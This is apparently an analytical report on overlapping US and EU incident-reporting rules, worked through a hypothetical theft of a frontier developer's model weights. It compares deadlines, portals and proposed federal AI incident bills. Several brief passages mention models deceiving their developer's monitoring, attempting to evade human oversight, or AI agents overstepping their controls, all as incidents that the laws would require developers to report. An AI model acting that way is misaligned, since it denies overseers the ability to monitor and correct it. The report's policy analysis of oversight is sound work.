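The CSIRT would have Company A's warning by Thursday morning, and CISA would have its report by Saturday once the rule is in force. Neither has to publish what it receives. The thief can read the 8-K the following Wednesday, so the CSIRT has about six days, and CISA about four, to act before the thief learns that Company A has noticed the theft. An intruder who is still inside the network could then delete logs or copy anything else they can reach before losing access.

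In variant 2 the news might come out sooner, because once the company writes to thousands of users, some of them will post the message online. If the messages go out on Monday, investors could learn about the leaked chats from a screenshot two days before the 8-K. The company would probably prefer to notify users and file the 8-K on the same day, but it would then have to choose between making users wait for the securities lawyers and filing the 8-K with fewer facts.

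A delay granted by the US Attorney General postpones only the 8-K. The GDPR's exception, which depends on police advice, covers only the messages to users. US state breach laws commonly have exceptions for law enforcement too. The NIS2 and GDPR reports to authorities remain due in any case.

Suppose the Attorney General grants a 30-day delay because American agencies are watching the intruder. In variant 1 the delay would probably work, since the other reports go to government bodies that can keep them confidential, although the NIS2 authority can inform the public after consulting the company. In variant 2 Company A would also have to persuade a European police force to advise silence, or write to its EU users during the 30 days. An American national security investigation could then depend on another government's cooperation, and that government may not know why the Americans want to wait.

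### When an early report makes a later one look late

Company A's prompt report under one law could make its report under another look late. Suppose staff are reasonably certain by Tuesday at 09:00 that an outsider has access to the server, which also holds the chat logs. The company sends its NIS2 early warning on Wednesday morning and gives Tuesday as the time of discovery. A data protection authority that sees the warning could count the GDPR's 72 hours from Tuesday and treat the notice as due on Friday at 09:00. A notice sent on Saturday morning would then look a day late.

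The company can reasonably answer that on Tuesday it knew about an intruder but was not yet reasonably certain that the intruder had compromised personal data. This answer works only if the company's records from Tuesday are consistent with it. A more secretive company that sent nothing until Wednesday afternoon would never have created the awkward document, so companies have a reason to delay even though the law is meant to encourage early warnings. Company A can partly protect itself by stating in each report what it knows, what it only suspects, and since when.

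Shareholders' lawyers could similarly compare the company's statements. If the company tells one authority on Saturday that it has lost its most valuable asset, and management takes another three weeks to decide that the loss is material, the first report is good evidence of unreasonable delay. CIRCIA's limits on using a report against the company that filed it would not cover what it writes to a European authority.

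A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, gives companies some protection from lawsuits when they voluntarily share technical warning signs of an attack. A stopgap measure keeps that protection in place only until December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). If it lapses, Company A's lawyers may be slower to approve a warning to other developers.

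A public disclosure can also prompt inquiries from authorities the company never notified. After news of the Hugging Face hack, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI on August 3 to preserve its records, citing possible violations of consumer protection and data privacy law. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on August 20 and California's issued one on September 30, as Dempsey recounts in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. The 15 attorneys general wrote that they relied on facts already in the public record, and an 8-K about stolen weights would add similar facts to that record.

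### What GAO heard from industry

The best-known evidence on the burden of overlapping reports comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Between May 2025 and July 2026, the GAO brought together representatives of regulated industries to discuss federal cybersecurity rules and how to make them more consistent.

GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) covers two panels held in May 2025, each with six participants. A few participants, defined in the report as two to four of the 12, described organizations spending tens of millions of dollars to comply with cybersecurity rules. A few also said that compliance takes up more than 50% of staff time. One said that up to seven auditors might ask an organization for the same information. Participants also saw some benefits, and a few said that executives had been reluctant to invest in security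 before the rules required it.

The second report, GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (March 2026), summarizes a three-hour discussion in September 2025 among seven participants, each from a different sector. GAO recruited them by contacting, in random order, organizations that had commented on the CIRCIA proposal or on an earlier White House request about harmonizing cybersecurity rules. One participant's sector already had to report incidents to its regulator within an hour, and would have to report again within 72 hours under CIRCIA. Another said that gathering information for several agencies quickly was difficult and technically burdensome. A few wanted assurances that agencies would not use incident reports to penalize the companies that filed them, and wanted the bodies that enforce rules to be separate from those that help with security.

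GAO held its most recent panel in July 2026 and published the results on September 28. The six participants included two each from energy, financial services, and healthcare. They said that conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much more difficult (Geller, 2026, *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*). *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a summary by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, adds that most of the six said either the CIRCIA proposal or the SEC rule conflicted with their own sector's requirements. Participants from finance said a credit union might have to report a single incident within 72 hours to its regulator, within 24 to 72 hours under CIRCIA, and within four business days under the SEC rule, with a different definition each time.

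These opinions come from 25 seats at four discussions, and GAO does not present them as the collective view of any sector. In the 2026 reports, "a few" can mean a single person. People who comment on a proposed rule also tend to want to change it. None of the panels measured how many hours a duplicate report takes or what an agency gains from receiving it sooner. One participant in September 2025 suggested studying whether reporting in 48 hours has any economic benefit over reporting in 72.

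GAO's own review of the rules is firmer evidence of the overlap. *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), which GAO published in July, reports that a staff search of the federal code found 117 cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies. Of these regulations, 48 required private companies to report incidents. An earlier federal count, which included proposals, reached 52. The overlap varies greatly by sector. Fifteen of the 19 rules for financial services require incident reports, as do seven of the 15 for information technology but only two of the 19 for energy.

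### Do banks and utilities resemble AI developers?

Google, which represented the information technology sector, was the only organization on the September 2025 panel that develops frontier models. GAO kept most comments anonymous, so readers cannot tell which were Google's. Conclusions about AI developers therefore rest mostly on evidence about other companies.

A bank files duplicate reports largely because several American financial regulators have overlapping responsibilities. Company A has no dedicated federal regulator of that kind, and most of its filings are European (five of seven in variant 1 and nine of eleven in variant 2). GAO counted only federal rules, so even if Congress merged them all, Company A's filing deadlines would change little. In September 2025, a few of GAO's participants noted that large organizations must often comply with competing regulations in different jurisdictions.

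The cost figures are a poor guide to the cost of reporting a weight theft, because they cover audits, security plans and all other compliance work at organizations that may deal with reportable incidents every year. Thefts of frontier weights are rare, and a developer with more than $500 million in revenue can afford lawyers to prepare eleven filings. A startup with 40 employees would have to file fewer reports, but the same two people might have to write all of them.

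The complaint about staff time during an incident applies even more strongly to AI developers. The few engineers who can tell which files the intruder copied, and whether the copy is complete, probably also have to get the intruder out. Between Thursday and Saturday, lawyers working on up to six forms would want to talk to these engineers.

AI might reduce this work. In *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, Healey and Pearl (2026) argue that harmonizing cybersecurity rules has never been less important, because AI can take over much of the duplicative and burdensome compliance work. That seems right for the drafting. A frontier developer could easily have a model turn one set of facts into six forms, as long as the intruder could not read the drafts. But a model cannot align the deadlines, and somebody still has to decide when the company became aware of the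 theft and whether to tell users. The disputes described above arise from those decisions, so automating the drafting would leave most of them in place.

### The case for separate reports

The recipients need different facts. A CSIRT, or a security team at another developer, needs the thief's network addresses, the account the thief used and the flaw that let the thief in. It needs them within hours, even if some turn out to be wrong, because a delay may allow the theft of a second set of weights, which is worse than an analyst losing an afternoon to a false lead. Publishing the same details would help other attackers.

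Investors need to know how the loss may affect the company's sales and legal position more than they need technical details such as a network address. Management can rarely judge those effects on the first day. All investors also need to receive the information at the same time, since anyone who received it earlier could trade on it. A rough guess that would be useful to a CSIRT could, if it became public, cut the company's market value by billions and then prove wrong within days.

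People whose chats leaked need a different message, a plain one about what the intruder could read and what they can do about it. They may not care that the weights were stolen. The company cannot write this message until it knows whose logs were on the server, which may take longer to establish than how the thief got in.

A single report would have to reach all of these readers at the same time and with the same level of secrecy. Sending it on Thursday morning would give investors speculation, but waiting until the following Wednesday would leave other developers uninformed for six more days. Separate reports also let a company speak more freely to a body that cannot fine it. GAO's participants wanted something similar when they asked for enforcement to be kept apart from security help. Several participants in September 2025 were wary even of giving one body authority over the consistency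 of the rules, fearing a one-size-fits-all approach.

This reasoning justifies one report for each kind of reader, but it is a much weaker justification for several reports to readers who want the same information. In variant 2, Company A could have to send nearly identical technical accounts to one CSIRT under NIS2 and to another under the Cyber Resilience Act, both by Saturday at 09:00. If the server also held defense information, the Defense Department would want a third account by the same hour, and CISA would want a fourth once its rule is in force.

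## Proposals for a single reporting channel in the United States

A single reporting channel is any arrangement that lets one filing satisfy several reporting duties. The United States does not yet have one that would help Company A. CIRCIA would let a report to another federal agency count as a report to CISA, but the rule implementing this is still pending. California and New York can accept a federal report in place of a state report, but no existing federal rule clearly meets their conditions. Proposals in Congress would require AI developers to report weight thefts to the Commerce Department. These would give Company A another report to file, because the state reports they might replace are not required after a theft that has injured nobody.

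### What came of the 2023 plan

CIRCIA set up the Cyber Incident Reporting Council, a group of federal agencies led by the Department of Homeland Security, to coordinate the government's reporting rules. In September 2023 the Council counted 52 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, 45 in force and seven proposed. It recommended that agencies adopt a model definition of a reportable incident, a model timeline and a common form wherever practicable. It also wanted the government to study better ways to receive reports, possibly through a single portal.

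A common form would save Company A some writing, and a portal would save it from sending the same answers to several agencies. But the company would still have to study each law to find out whether it had to report. Only a common definition of a reportable incident would remove that work, and this is harder for agencies to agree on because they want reports for different purposes.

The Council's model definition would cover Company A's theft because, like CISA's proposed rule under CIRCIA, it includes a substantial loss of confidentiality. It also includes an incident that a company is still investigating and that could reasonably lead to such a loss. A company that had found an intruder near its weights, but did not know whether the intruder had taken any files, might have to report sooner under the model definition than under CISA's proposed rule, which requires the loss to have happened.

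The Council could only make recommendations, and agencies have adopted them piecemeal. The 72-hour deadline is the most widely adopted, though Congress had already written it into CIRCIA. The proposed rule for civilian contractors now uses it too, but the SEC has kept its own deadline. GAO counted 48 reporting rules in 2026. Its method differed from the Council's, but there is no sign of a large reduction.

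The government is far from having a common reporting form, and even CISA may end up with more than one. Mascellino notes that when the agency announced its new form for voluntary reports in November 2026, it did not mention CIRCIA or say whether companies would use the same form under the pending rule.

In 2024 Senators Gary Peters and James Lankford introduced a bill to create a committee that would align the rules, chaired by the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The committee's work would have covered independent regulators such as the SEC. A Senate committee approved the bill, but it lapsed when that Congress ended, and the senators reintroduced it in 2025. Geller reports that in July 2026 companies were still describing conflicting rules to GAO.

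The current director, Sean Cairncross, said in September 2026 that CIRCIA would harmonize incident reporting, according to Federal News Network. This may be too optimistic, because CISA's rule cannot change another agency's deadline or definition. CISA can help mainly by asking for the same information as other agencies, or by accepting reports that companies have already sent to those agencies.

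### CIRCIA's exception for similar reports

Under an exception in CIRCIA, a company does not have to report to CISA if a law, regulation or contract already requires it to give another federal agency substantially similar information within a substantially similar time. The other agency must also have an agreement with CISA and a way to send it the reports. Under the 2024 proposal, CISA would list these agreements on its website, and each company would have to check that one covered its report.

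The Defense Department's contract clause is probably the best candidate for the exception. If the server holding Company A's weights also held covered defense information, the company would have to report to both the Defense Department and CISA by Saturday at 09:00. Both agencies want technical details and can keep them confidential, so a single report could serve both if they had an agreement in place. If the server held no such information, Company A would not have to report to the Defense Department. A voluntary report would not qualify, because the exception covers only required reports.

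A Form 8-K is a poor substitute for a report to CISA. Company A's 8-K is due four days after CISA's deadline, or months later if the Attorney General allows a delay. It can also leave out the technical details that CISA needs to warn other companies. If the theft were immaterial, Company A would not file an 8-K.

CISA could read a company's 8-K without an agreement with the SEC, because 8-Ks are public. But an 8-K detailed enough for CISA would also reveal details that the intruder could use. If a report to CISA replaced the 8-K, investors would not learn of the attack. The two agencies could at least align their terminology. Another option is to let companies postpone the 8-K while CISA responds to the attack, but only the SEC or Congress could allow this, and investors would learn of the attack later.

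Fein and colleagues report that CISA's 2024 proposal identified no existing requirement that would satisfy the exception. At the June 2026 town halls, participants from several sectors asked CISA to align its rule with SEC rules, the health privacy law HIPAA and other federal and state requirements. Officials promised to coordinate with other agencies but did not commit to revisiting what counts as "substantially similar". Fein and colleagues conclude that any harmonization could be limited, a less encouraging view than Cairncross's statement.

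Some town hall participants also worried about the security risk of gathering details of many companies' systems, defenses and unfixed flaws in one place. This is a reason to limit what a single channel collects, but it does not clearly favor separate reports, because a thief could steal the same description from any agency that received it.

Even a broad exception would eliminate few of Company A's filings, since most of them are European. It would matter more to a developer that works mainly for the American government and has few customers abroad.

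### When a state accepts a federal report

California's and New York's AI laws both provide for deemed compliance, which means treating a report made under one law as satisfying another. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose. AGORA's copy of SB 53 sets two conditions:

- The federal document must contain standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. It does not have to require a report to the state.
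- It must be "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk".

A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares its intent to the Office. Meeting the standard then counts as complying with SB 53's section on incident reports. The developer must still publish its safety framework and send the state its summaries of catastrophic risk, because those duties are in a different section.

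CIRCIA's proposed rule would probably fail the first condition because it covers only cyber incidents. If a developer lost control of a model operating factory machinery and the machinery injured a worker, California would require a report. CISA might not require one if nobody had compromised a computer system and the factory kept running. A model that deceived its developer's monitoring could also be reportable in California without being a cyber incident. For weight theft, however, the proposed rule is stricter than SB 53, since it has a shorter deadline and does not require an injury.

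A developer might ask California to designate CIRCIA for weight theft alone. SB 53 gives some support for this, because it treats a developer as complying only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard. The second condition, which concerns the federal law's purpose, would still be an obstacle. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022 to protect critical infrastructure, whereas SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as large-scale harm to which a frontier model contributes. The two overlap when a model carries out a cyberattack, but CIRCIA was not written to address such attacks specifically. CISA could strengthen the case by stating that purpose in the final rule.

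The SEC's rule fails both conditions more clearly. Its purpose is to inform investors, and it would not require a company to report a death caused by a stolen model unless the incident was also material to them. Its deadline is shorter than California's 15 days, but that would not make up for these failures.

Under the second condition, a federal law could require exactly the right report and still not qualify because Congress had passed it for another reason. There is a case for considering purpose, though the test may seem formalistic. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers who want to harmonize cyber reporting need a framework that ties reports to public policy purposes. An agency that collects reports to protect power stations may not ask what a stolen model can do, or have staff who could assess the answer. A better condition might be that the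 federal recipient will use the report to reduce catastrophic risk, whatever the law's original aim.

The voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published in October 2026 is closer in purpose, since it concerns AI agents that overstep their controls. According to Hoefer, it also provides channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the agencies. Being voluntary does not rule it out, because SB 53 allows California to designate a guidance document. However, the guidance does not cover thefts by outsiders, so it does not match California's category for weight theft.

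The White House task force's planned reporting process could be a better match, because it is meant to cover breaches and hacks as well as models that overstep their limits. The process would need to produce a published document with clear standards before California could compare them with its own.

Deemed compliance also carries a risk for developers. A developer that chooses to follow a designated federal standard violates California law if it fails to meet that standard. Suppose Congress required developers to report every weight theft and California designated the federal law. If Company A relied on that law and then failed to report its silent theft, it would violate both laws, even though SB 53 alone would not have required a report. In return, it would avoid a second report only in the rare case where a theft had injured someone. Many developers might prefer to keep the two duties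 separate.

New York's RAISE Act has a similar provision, which the Department of Financial Services administers. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a developer relying on a federal standard must also send the department copies of any critical safety incident reports that the standard requires. The department therefore learns of the incident without the developer having to write a second report. California's law does not say that the state must receive a copy, so its Office of Emergency Services might not learn of an incident reported to the federal government. The Office's annual summary would then be incomplete, because it covers only reports that the Office has reviewed.

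After New York's governor signed the final act in March 2026, Davis Polk wrote that no qualifying federal incident-reporting standard existed. The October guidance does not obviously change this, because New York also requires the federal standard to be at least substantially equivalent to its own, including for weight theft.

### Proposals for a federal AI incident law

Lawmakers have proposed a new federal report specifically for AI incidents. Three of their proposals would cover the theft of weights even if it caused no injury. The table compares these three.

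| Proposal | Recipient | First report due | Effect on state AI reporting duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026 | Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 15 days after discovery | Could displace them |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | Seven days after the developer knows or reasonably believes that the event occurred | Leaves them in place |
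| FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours after the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief | Would displace them |

The Great American AI Act draft is the broadest of the three. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, reportable incidents would include unauthorized access to weights, their modification or exfiltration, failures of a model's risk-mitigation measures, and loss of control. Reports would go to CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for evaluating AI models. The draft's transparency and audit requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could preempt three state laws on frontier developers.

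Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who released the draft, later turned one part of it into the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees in July. The bill shortened the draft's deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and replaced the CAISI director with the new under secretary.

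Company A would have to report by Saturday at 09:00 under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill seems to cover unreleased models like the stolen one, because the report must state whether an incident is associated with internal use of a model. Company A might object that the bill covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of violation.

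Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would require reports of dangerous behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight, and quote its sponsor calling it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". They don't name the bill, but it is probably Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act. Moran's bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9477 (119th)* (2026).

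The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) covers theft by people as well as dangerous behavior by models. It also covers attempted thefts that the developer thinks had a credible prospect of success, so Company A would probably still have had to report if it had stopped Monday's transfer halfway. The theft was confirmed on Wednesday, so the report would be due the following Wednesday, the same day as the 8-K.

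Moran's bill would also address two weaknesses of the existing laws. The Commerce Secretary would decide which models the bill covers based on their capabilities and other thresholds, so it could include a small biology model even if that model needed little computing power. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to consult developers and other experts on the thresholds. The report would also have to describe any known or reasonably suspected implications for national security or public safety, which the general laws do not require.

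Developers might report more candidly under this bill, because nobody could use the report as evidence against them in a lawsuit, and regulators could not base enforcement on it, except to enforce the reporting law itself. Shareholders and others could still hold the developer liable for the theft, but they would have to prove their case with independent evidence.

Merken and Scarcella report that another Senate proposal would let the Commerce Secretary require developers to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. This evidence could reveal poor security around a model's weights, but the proposal would impose a duty of care without requiring developers to report a theft.

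### Which duties would remain

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including the reporting of weight exfiltration. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bar covers laws already in force. California could argue that SB 53 is not new, while a developer could answer that the bill stops states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them. States would keep their generally applicable laws, so data breach laws would still protect people whose chats leaked.

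States would lose no reports of silent weight thefts, since their AI laws do not require any. But they could no longer choose to require them later by dropping the injury condition. The bill partly compensates by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive the federal reports and to sue developers that break the reporting rules. California's attorney general could then learn of the theft of Company A's weights.

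By contrast, Moran's bill does not generally ban state reporting laws, so deemed compliance could become useful. California could plausibly accept a federal deadline of seven days, because its own is 15 days. New York would have more difficulty, because its deadline is only 72 hours. The Commerce Secretary could solve this by using their power under the bill to set a shorter federal deadline.

Neither bill would replace the reports owed to CISA or the SEC. The AI Incident Reporting Act directs the Commerce Secretary to minimize duplication as far as practicable and allows the Secretary to coordinate with other agencies, but it does not excuse a developer from any existing duty. Without further steps, Company A would have to report the same break-in to both Commerce and CISA.

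This reflects a disagreement about whether AI incidents need a separate agency. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that recent testing failures at frontier laboratories came from faulty test environments, not from models outsmarting the people overseeing them, and that cybersecurity standards already several years old could have prevented them. Thallam thinks Congress could plausibly respond with an incident-reporting regime. If this diagnosis is right, CISA has much of the relevant expertise, particularly for theft by an outsider, which is an even more conventional security failure. But Commerce's model evaluators are better placed to judge how dangerous a stolen model is.

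CIRCIA's exception could let Commerce and CISA use the same report. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline, like CIRCIA's, starts with a reasonable belief, and the under secretary could add questions to the form by regulation. If those questions covered the technical details CISA needs, and the two agencies signed an agreement, Company A could send one confidential report to Commerce by Saturday at 09:00 and would not have to report separately to CISA. This would require Congress to pass the bill, CISA to finish its rule and both agencies to agree on what to ask.

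## The EU's proposed single-entry point

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single-entry point, one website where companies would file incident reports under several EU laws. Company A could use it to report the break-in under NIS2 and the leaked chat logs under the GDPR. It would still report to the EU's AI Office separately, and if the thief took only weights, Company A would file as many reports as it would without the website. National governments have since rejected a central website and want each country to run its own.

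### How the portal would work

The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. A new Article 23a in NIS2 would require ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to build and maintain the portal. Amendments to the individual laws would direct companies to report there. *Regulatory Simplification*, a commentary by the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, quotes the proposed wording of Article 23 of NIS2, under which companies would report significant incidents "via the single-entry point established pursuant to Article 23a".

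The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* sums up the principle as "report once, share many". A company would log in and describe the incident, and the portal would send the report to each authority designated under the relevant law. The company could add to its report later, which suits laws such as NIS2 that require reports in stages.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to national officials, lists five laws for which companies would have to use the portal:

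- NIS2
- the GDPR
- DORA, which covers the digital security of banks and other financial firms
- the CER Directive, which covers the resilience of critical services to threats such as sabotage and natural disasters
- eIDAS, which covers electronic identification and services such as digital signatures.

Only the first two matter to Company A. Rules for electricity networks and aviation are expected to join the list later, according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *The EU’s new Digital Omnibus*.

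ENISA would have 18 months after the law entered into force to build the portal. It would test the portal for each law it covers, and the Commission would assess whether the portal worked reliably and kept reports confidential. If it failed, the date when companies must start using it would be delayed by up to six months.

The Commission also wants common templates, modeled partly on DORA's standard forms for financial firms. For personal data breaches, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) would draft a template, which the Commission could revise and make binding. A good template would ask for each fact only once, so that Company A would not have to describe the same intruder in two formats.

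ENISA already runs a reporting platform for the Cyber Resilience Act. The national CSIRT that receives a manufacturer's report passes it to the CSIRTs of other countries where the product is sold, though it can delay this in exceptional cases for security reasons.

The Commission says the new portal may build on this platform. It does not list the Cyber Resilience Act among the five laws, but Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* includes it among the regimes the proposal would affect. The difference may not matter much in practice, since ENISA would run both systems and could put them behind one login.

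### What would stay the same

The portal would change where companies file reports, but hardly any of the rules on what they must report. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that NIS2 would keep its definition of a significant incident, its duty to report without undue delay and its list of required information. The Commission has told governments that the authorities receiving the reports would keep their roles and powers. Company A's lawyers would still have to work out whose trade secret the weights are, and the company could face separate investigations by a cybersecurity authority and a data protection authority.

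DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, calls the portal a positive step in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), but asks for one harmonized template and better-aligned deadlines because the current deadlines force companies to file premature updates. *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting* reports that financial firms doubt the portal will simplify their obligations.

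Assuming the portal halves reporting costs, the Commission estimates that it would save €41.5 million a year across the 160,000 organizations under NIS2, or about €260 each. If the portal cut costs by 80%, which the Commission considers possible, the saving would be about €415 each. These averages probably include many organizations with nothing to report in a given year, so the saving per incident would be higher, though still negligible for a frontier developer.

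The better argument for the portal is that, in the first days after an attack, staff could spend less time on forms and more on getting the intruder out. The Commission cites a survey in which 82% of organizations said they had to notify more than one authority of a cybersecurity incident, and 21% said they had to notify five.

### Fewer and later reports of personal data breaches

The Digital Omnibus would change the GDPR more substantially. Companies would have to notify the data protection authority of a breach only if it is likely to pose a high risk to people, and they would have 96 hours instead of 72.

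| Likely risk to people | Current duty | Proposed duty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is unlikely | Keep an internal record | Keep an internal record |
| Some risk | Notify the authority within 72 hours | Keep an internal record |
| High risk | Notify the authority within 72 hours and tell the people affected | Notify the authority within 96 hours and tell the people affected |

In variant 2 the risk is probably high, so Company A would still have to notify the authority, but its deadline would move from 09:00 on Saturday to 09:00 on Sunday. The Commission says it proposed the longer period in response to requests from smaller businesses and to the problem of weekends. A company that discovered a breach on Friday at 17:00 would have until Tuesday evening instead of Monday evening, but Company A's extra day would fall on a weekend.

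The extra day would also separate two deadlines that now coincide. The 72-hour notification under NIS2 would still be due on Saturday at 09:00. Company A could send both reports on Saturday and forgo the extra day, or use the extra day and return to the portal on Sunday to send the GDPR report.

The higher threshold matters more in variant 1 because Company A could accept that the theft created some risk and still not notify the authority, as long as a high risk was unlikely. It would have to document the breach and be able to defend its assessment if the authority asked.

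However, the proposal would make it harder to argue that weights never contain personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a May 2026 draft showing national governments' changes to the Commission's text, refers to sensitive personal data "memorised in the AI system or AI model". The Commission's presentation likewise refers to a model retaining such data. Both are much closer to the EDPB's view than to the Hamburg authority's view that language models do not store personal data. A developer might therefore avoid a breach notice but find it harder to refuse a person's erasure request.

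The EDPB would also prepare a list of circumstances in which a breach is likely to create a high risk. The May draft adds a second list, of circumstances in which a breach is not likely to do so. An entry about stolen AI models on either list would settle much of the uncertainty in variant 1. Without one, Company A would still have to assess the risk itself.

The May draft keeps the higher threshold. Its explanation of the change does not mention the longer 96-hour deadline, so it does not show whether governments accept that deadline.

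### Are AI Act incidents included?

Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's May draft would bring AI Act incidents into the single-entry point. DIGITALEUROPE asked in February 2026 for the final law to add both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, but the May draft still lists only the Commission's original five laws.

The title of a later draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adds the AI Act to the laws that the Digital Omnibus would amend. The package also deals with the use of personal data in AI, so the new title does not show that AI incidents would go through the portal. The European Parliament's committees published their own draft in June. CENTR's *EU Policy Update* (2026), a summary by an association of internet domain registries, describes the changes to incident reporting as common templates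 for data breaches and guidance on interpreting NIS2. It does not mention AI incidents.

The cost of connecting another law to the portal is unlikely to be the obstacle. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later presentation to governments, estimates it at €500,000. A more likely obstacle is that the AI Office is part of the Commission, while reports under the other laws mostly go to national authorities. An EU portal could easily send a report to both, but a national website would be an odd way to reach the AI Office.

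Adding the AI Act to the single-entry point would also leave the Act's main uncertainty in place, because Company A's lawyers would still have to decide whether a theft that has hurt nobody is a serious incident. But if the company had signed the Code of Practice, it could send the AI Office its first report along with Saturday's NIS2 notification, two days before the Code's deadline.

### What Company A would save

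The table compares where Company A would file its European reports in variant 2, assuming that it has signed the Code and that the chat logs came from an installed app.

| Report | Now | Commission's proposal | Council's May draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | National CSIRT or other authority | ENISA's portal | National entry point |
| GDPR | Data protection authority | ENISA's portal | National entry point, possibly in another country |
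| Cyber Resilience Act | ENISA's existing platform | Existing platform, possibly combined with the portal | ENISA's existing platform |
| Code of Practice | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office |
| Places to file | 4 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |

Company A would file in fewer places but would still submit almost as many reports, because NIS2 would keep its three reporting stages. The clearest reduction would come on Saturday, when one submission could serve as both the NIS2 notification and the GDPR notice.

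In variant 1 the company would probably file only under NIS2, through the portal, and under the Code, to the AI Office. It would still file in two places, as it does now. Neither variant would change its reports to American agencies and investors.

A shared form could also reveal more than Company A intended. If the portal sent the whole form to every recipient, the data protection authority would learn about the stolen weights, which a separate GDPR notice can leave out, and might ask whether they contain personal data. The designers could prevent this by having the portal send each authority only the answers required by the law it enforces. But a shared account would make contradictions between reports less likely.

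The Commission's portal would help most if Company A had no main establishment in the EU and owed GDPR notices to as many as 27 authorities. If the portal could send one notice to all of them, it would save the company far more than the Commission's average of €260.

### A target for hackers?

In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden argued against a central portal in their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). Their most serious objection is that the portal would gather information about weaknesses in public and private organizations across 27 countries. A successful attack on it could threaten national security, and an outage could stop companies in all of those countries from reporting.

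This concern applies strongly to weight theft, because a detailed report from Company A might describe an unfixed flaw in the systems that protect its other models. An intruder who could read the portal's traffic would also learn on Thursday, six days before the public 8-K, that the company had noticed the theft.

The Commission answered an earlier version of this objection in February, after ENISA had discussed possible designs with more than 150 participants from national governments. The Commission said the portal could work without storing reports centrally, and so without a single point of failure. A hacker would then find no archive of old reports, but one who controlled the portal might still read new reports as they passed through. Encrypting each report so that only the receiving authority could open it would reduce this risk. If the portal went down, the proposal would require authorities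 to accept reports by other means.

National portals could be attacked too. A successful attack on one would expose fewer organizations than an attack on an EU portal, but 27 countries would each have to defend a system instead of ENISA defending one. If several frontier developers reported in the same country, its portal would be nearly as attractive as an EU portal to someone looking for model weights.

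The six governments also fear that a central portal would weaken the trust between companies and their national CSIRTs, which help victims as well as receive reports. The Commission replied that companies and authorities could still contact each other directly, and that countries could connect their existing platforms to the portal. An authority could still assign a case number and offer help after receiving a report. This seems a good answer as long as the portal delivers reports immediately. Company A could also phone the CSIRT on Wednesday, before filling in any form.

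Finally, the governments point out that most organizations operate in only one or a few countries, so the portal would add complexity for them without simplifying much. The survey that the Commission cites partly undercuts this objection, since even a purely domestic company may have to notify several authorities. But a national website could also solve that problem, so the added benefit of an EU-wide portal goes mainly to companies that report in several countries, such as Company A.

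### The governments' alternative

The May draft would replace the central portal with a national entry point in each member state. A company would submit one notification, which would reach all the competent authorities in that country. Governments could build a new website or connect the systems they already have. ENISA would run only an information point to help companies find out which reporting duties they have. In the version the six governments had suggested, companies could browse ENISA's information site anonymously, and it would not collect reports.

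The number of national entry points Company A would have to use would depend on which countries its authorities are in. If it reported under NIS2 in the Netherlands and under the GDPR in Ireland, it would have to use two. BSA, a software industry group, complained in May that the governments were choosing fragmented and overlapping national channels over a single European one.

National systems could also cost more. The Commission put the initial cost of its portal at €6 million, plus eight staff to maintain it. It estimated the cost of a national platform covering only two or three laws at €150,000 to €1.5 million, and possibly more for complex designs. If all 27 countries built one, the total would be about €4 million to €40 million. Countries that already have a suitable platform would spend less.

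Both sides agree that a portal cannot make up for inconsistent rules. The six governments want to align deadlines, templates and definitions first, and DIGITALEUROPE wants the final law to create an EU portal and align templates and deadlines. Of these changes, aligning definitions would save Company A the most legal work, but the Omnibus would not change the NIS2 definition of a significant incident.

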